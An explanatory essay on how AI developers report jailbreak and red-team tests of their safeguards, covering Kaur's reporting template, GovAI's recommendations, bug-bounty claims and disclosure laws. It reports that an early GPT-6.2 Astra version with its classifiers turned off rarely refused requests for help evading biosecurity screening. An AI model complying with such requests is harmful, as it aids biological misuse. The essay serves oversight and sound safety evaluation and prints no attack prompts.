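Kaur reviewed nine public documents from 2023 to 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4 report, Anthropic's Claude 4 system card and Meta's Llama 3 paper. Only one measured outcome in the nine documents came with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly results were correlated, which readers need to know to interpret those numbers. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and because it ends in 2025, it doesn't show what system cards disclose in late 2026.

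Even a report with exact counts can omit the failure rate per response. The Claude 2 model card of July 2023 reports that four of 328 prompts were flagged, but not how many responses were harmful. Readers may still be able to estimate the rate. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses. About half the responses to one of those prompts were harmful, which narrows the range to between 5 and 18. The failure rate per response would then be between 0.3% and 1.1%.

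### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, to be completed for each model and category of harm before a developer uses a clean result in a safety case. The fields fall into five groups:

| Group | What the developer reports | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The test | Category of harm and threat model, attack procedure, and unit of trial | A campaign of 100 messages is one trial, not 100 |
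| The counts | Trials, failures, responses per prompt, correlation between results, effective sample size, and two upper confidence bounds | The second bound allows for similar prompts giving similar results |
| The test's power | Smallest effect the test was designed to detect, chance of detecting it, success rates on weak and strong systems, evidence per trial, total evidence, and evidence required | A search that rarely finds flaws proves little when it fails |
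| Generalisation | Similarity to real use, consistency when testers reword requests, and results on unfamiliar families of attack | A model may have learned to refuse only the test prompts |
| The conclusion | Strongest claim the test supports, and whether the suspected failure rate is too low for any practical test | The developer may need a different kind of evidence |

The last field is the most unusual. If a failure may be too rare for any practical test to find, the developer would say so there and name the other evidence it relies on, instead of running a larger benchmark.

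Kaur argues that a developer already has all the data needed to complete the template. That is true of the counts, but much less true of the success rates on weak and strong systems or the similarity to real attacks, which are hard to measure. A developer could fill in the counts now and mark the other fields as unknown, which would be more informative than leaving them out.

The template also has no fields for the grader's error rate, tester hours or known unfixed jailbreaks, so a developer could complete all 22 fields without disclosing that its grader misses a quarter of successful attacks.

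Besides the template, Kaur recommends that developers register their test plans and decision rules before testing, so they can't choose a flattering measure afterwards. Independent bodies would keep some test prompts private, and independent evaluators would judge whether a test was good enough to support the developer's claim.

### GovAI's case for reporting each configuration

Kaur's template asks for one set of results per model, for each category of harm. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, thinks that a single set is not enough. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations under four principles:

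- **Comparable results (1 and 2).** Developers would use shared benchmarks, with results for each category of biological risk and the rate at which safeguards block harmless prompts. They would also report in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
- **Deployment (3).** They would assess the safeguards separately for each major configuration, since access tiers and platforms may have different protections.
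- **Changing safeguards (4 and 5).** They would specify how protection must increase as a model becomes more useful for biological misuse, even within one capability tier. They would also explain how they reassess safeguards after new findings.
- **Legitimate science (6 and 7).** They would give vetted researchers trusted access as models become more scientifically capable, and add other forms of oversight wherever they relax the model's restrictions.

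The third recommendation matters most for interpreting red-team results, because attackers can choose the weakest configuration. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed in a chat app that handles 99% of a model's traffic, and 30% succeed on a business platform that handles the rest. The traffic-weighted average is about 1.3%, but an attacker who can open an account on the business platform would succeed 30% of the time.

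SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much test results can depend on the configuration tested. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested versions of the model with different safeguards before its release. With the full production safeguards, the model refused every request for help with evading biosecurity screening. When OpenAI turned off the external classifiers on an early version, the model rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

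If SecureBio had tested only the production version, it would have found no failures. The classifiers did nearly all of the blocking on those requests, so any jailbreak that got past them would probably have met little resistance from the early model. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports refusals by the model without its surrounding safeguards, but those refusals don't show how well the complete product resists attack. Readers need results for both the model alone and the complete product to know whether one layer would stop attacks that another misses.

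Three access tiers on four platforms make twelve configurations, and a developer can't afford to run a month-long expert campaign on each. GovAI asks only for the major ones, and developers could save work by testing shared components once. They would then need to explain which other configurations the result covers and separately test any that have different filters or permissions.

GovAI's recommendations concern biology, and GovAI acknowledges that they are not a complete method. Most current tests focus on the model's own safeguards and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI sketches a way to combine results for all three into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. A single level would be easy to use, but developers would still need to publish the results for each layer, because a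 strong classifier could otherwise hide the fact that the model rarely refuses harmful requests.

### Rewriting a clean result

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreaks. A version that claimed only what the test supports might read:

> Outside participants spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards before release. None submitted a jailbreak that met our definition of universal. If people like these find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, we can be 95% confident that they average no more than one per 330 hours. This result does not apply to attackers with better tools or more persistence, or to later versions of the safeguards.

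The figure of 330 hours comes from the rule of three (1,000/3) and is about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. The original claim is compatible with an average search that short, though it sounds much stronger.

The result looks even weaker when compared with an earlier Anthropic system. In Anthropic's 2025 public demonstration, participants found one universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,700 hours. If Fable 5 were as easy to break, a 1,000-hour programme would find no universal jailbreak about 76% of the time. Anthropic could make the rewritten statement more useful by adding its definition of "universal", the number of participants, the partial jailbreaks they found, and how often the same kind of programme breaks a weaker system.

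In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1." On its own, this sentence doesn't show how hard anyone looked for one.

Companies and attackers can disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A count of known jailbreaks should therefore include the definition of "jailbreak" used and a separate count of disputed cases.

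### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. Attackers can use a working prompt directly, and a description of which wordings nearly succeeded can give them a starting point. Publishing test prompts also lets developers train models to refuse those particular prompts.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding details, though sometimes a legitimate one. A competitor could copy a classifier's design from a detailed test report, and business customers may not want their special access arrangements made public. But a competitor would probably gain little from knowing the number of attempts or the grader's error rate. A company may prefer not to publish figures that make it look worse than its rivals.

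Some tests would not happen without anonymity, because companies might enter unreleased models in a competition only if the organisers withhold the models' names, as Gray Swan did for seven entries in 2025. Readers can use such results to study attacks in general, but not to choose a safer product. Organisers could still state whether each model was a production version, and could disclose its name after release if the company agreed in advance.

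Most items in the first table reveal nothing about how to carry out an attack. Developers can publish the number of attempts and failures, the hours spent, the general types of attack and the grader's error rate without publishing any prompts. They can also describe the scope of their safeguards. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it published a detailed list of the cyber harms its classifiers are and are not designed to prevent.

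Developers can also safely describe the access they gave testers. OpenAI has disclosed that it gave UK AISI access to safeguard prototypes, models with some protections removed, internal policies on biological misuse, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also turned off some defences so that the institute could test others separately. Readers need to know how much access testers had, because failing to break the safeguards with this much access would be stronger evidence that they work than failing with an ordinary account.

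Known unfixed jailbreaks are the hardest case for disclosure. If a developer publishes that three severe ones remain open, attackers learn that a search is worthwhile, though not where to look. The developer could instead give the figures to a regulator immediately and publish them after the repairs, along with how long each repair took. This would protect users in the meantime and still reveal a slow response eventually.

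OpenAI already does something similar for other corrections in the dated change log of its GPT-6 Astra card. The log records that the company corrected some health scores because of a misconfigured test. It also records that the company added a warning to its alignment results that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The same warning would apply equally to a jailbreak test that found no failures.

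### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has the most detailed expectations for safeguard testing. For models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk, companies that sign this voluntary code commit to checking how well their safeguards work and whether attackers can get around them. They also agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable evaluators.

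Most of the resulting detail goes to the EU's AI Office rather than to the public. Signatories send the office a report on each model, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken the safeguards.

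California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, review whether their safeguards are adequate, and use third parties to test them. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

SB 53 does not require a standard set of figures, so a developer could probably comply without reporting the number of attempts or the grader's error rate. The developer may also redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

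New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from The Paypers, a payments news site. California allows 15 days for most incidents. These incident reports are unlikely to reveal much about safeguard testing, because California's definition of an incident does not normally cover a jailbreak that a red team finds before anyone misuses it.

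Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds a stronger check. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could examine records that a developer won't publish, such as failed attempts and unfixed jailbreaks. The benefit to the public will depend on what auditors choose to examine and how much of their work they can disclose.

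### Who decides what outside evaluators publish

Until those audits begin, much of the independent evidence in the United States will come from evaluators whose access depends on contracts with the developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

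OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes a similar programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Delaying publication can be reasonable if it gives the developer time to fix a jailbreak. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its summary on 2 December. By then, OpenAI had corrected an early version's failure to refuse.

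Longer delays could make a report almost useless to customers, because developers replace their models quickly. Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September and released Fable 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November. An evaluator that agreed to wait two months after a launch would be describing a model about to be replaced.

When a report is redacted, readers can't tell whether the missing passage would change their view of the result. Contracts could let evaluators state, in their own words, whether a redaction hides anything that affects their conclusion. Readers would then know how far to trust the published version without the developer having to reveal confidential information.
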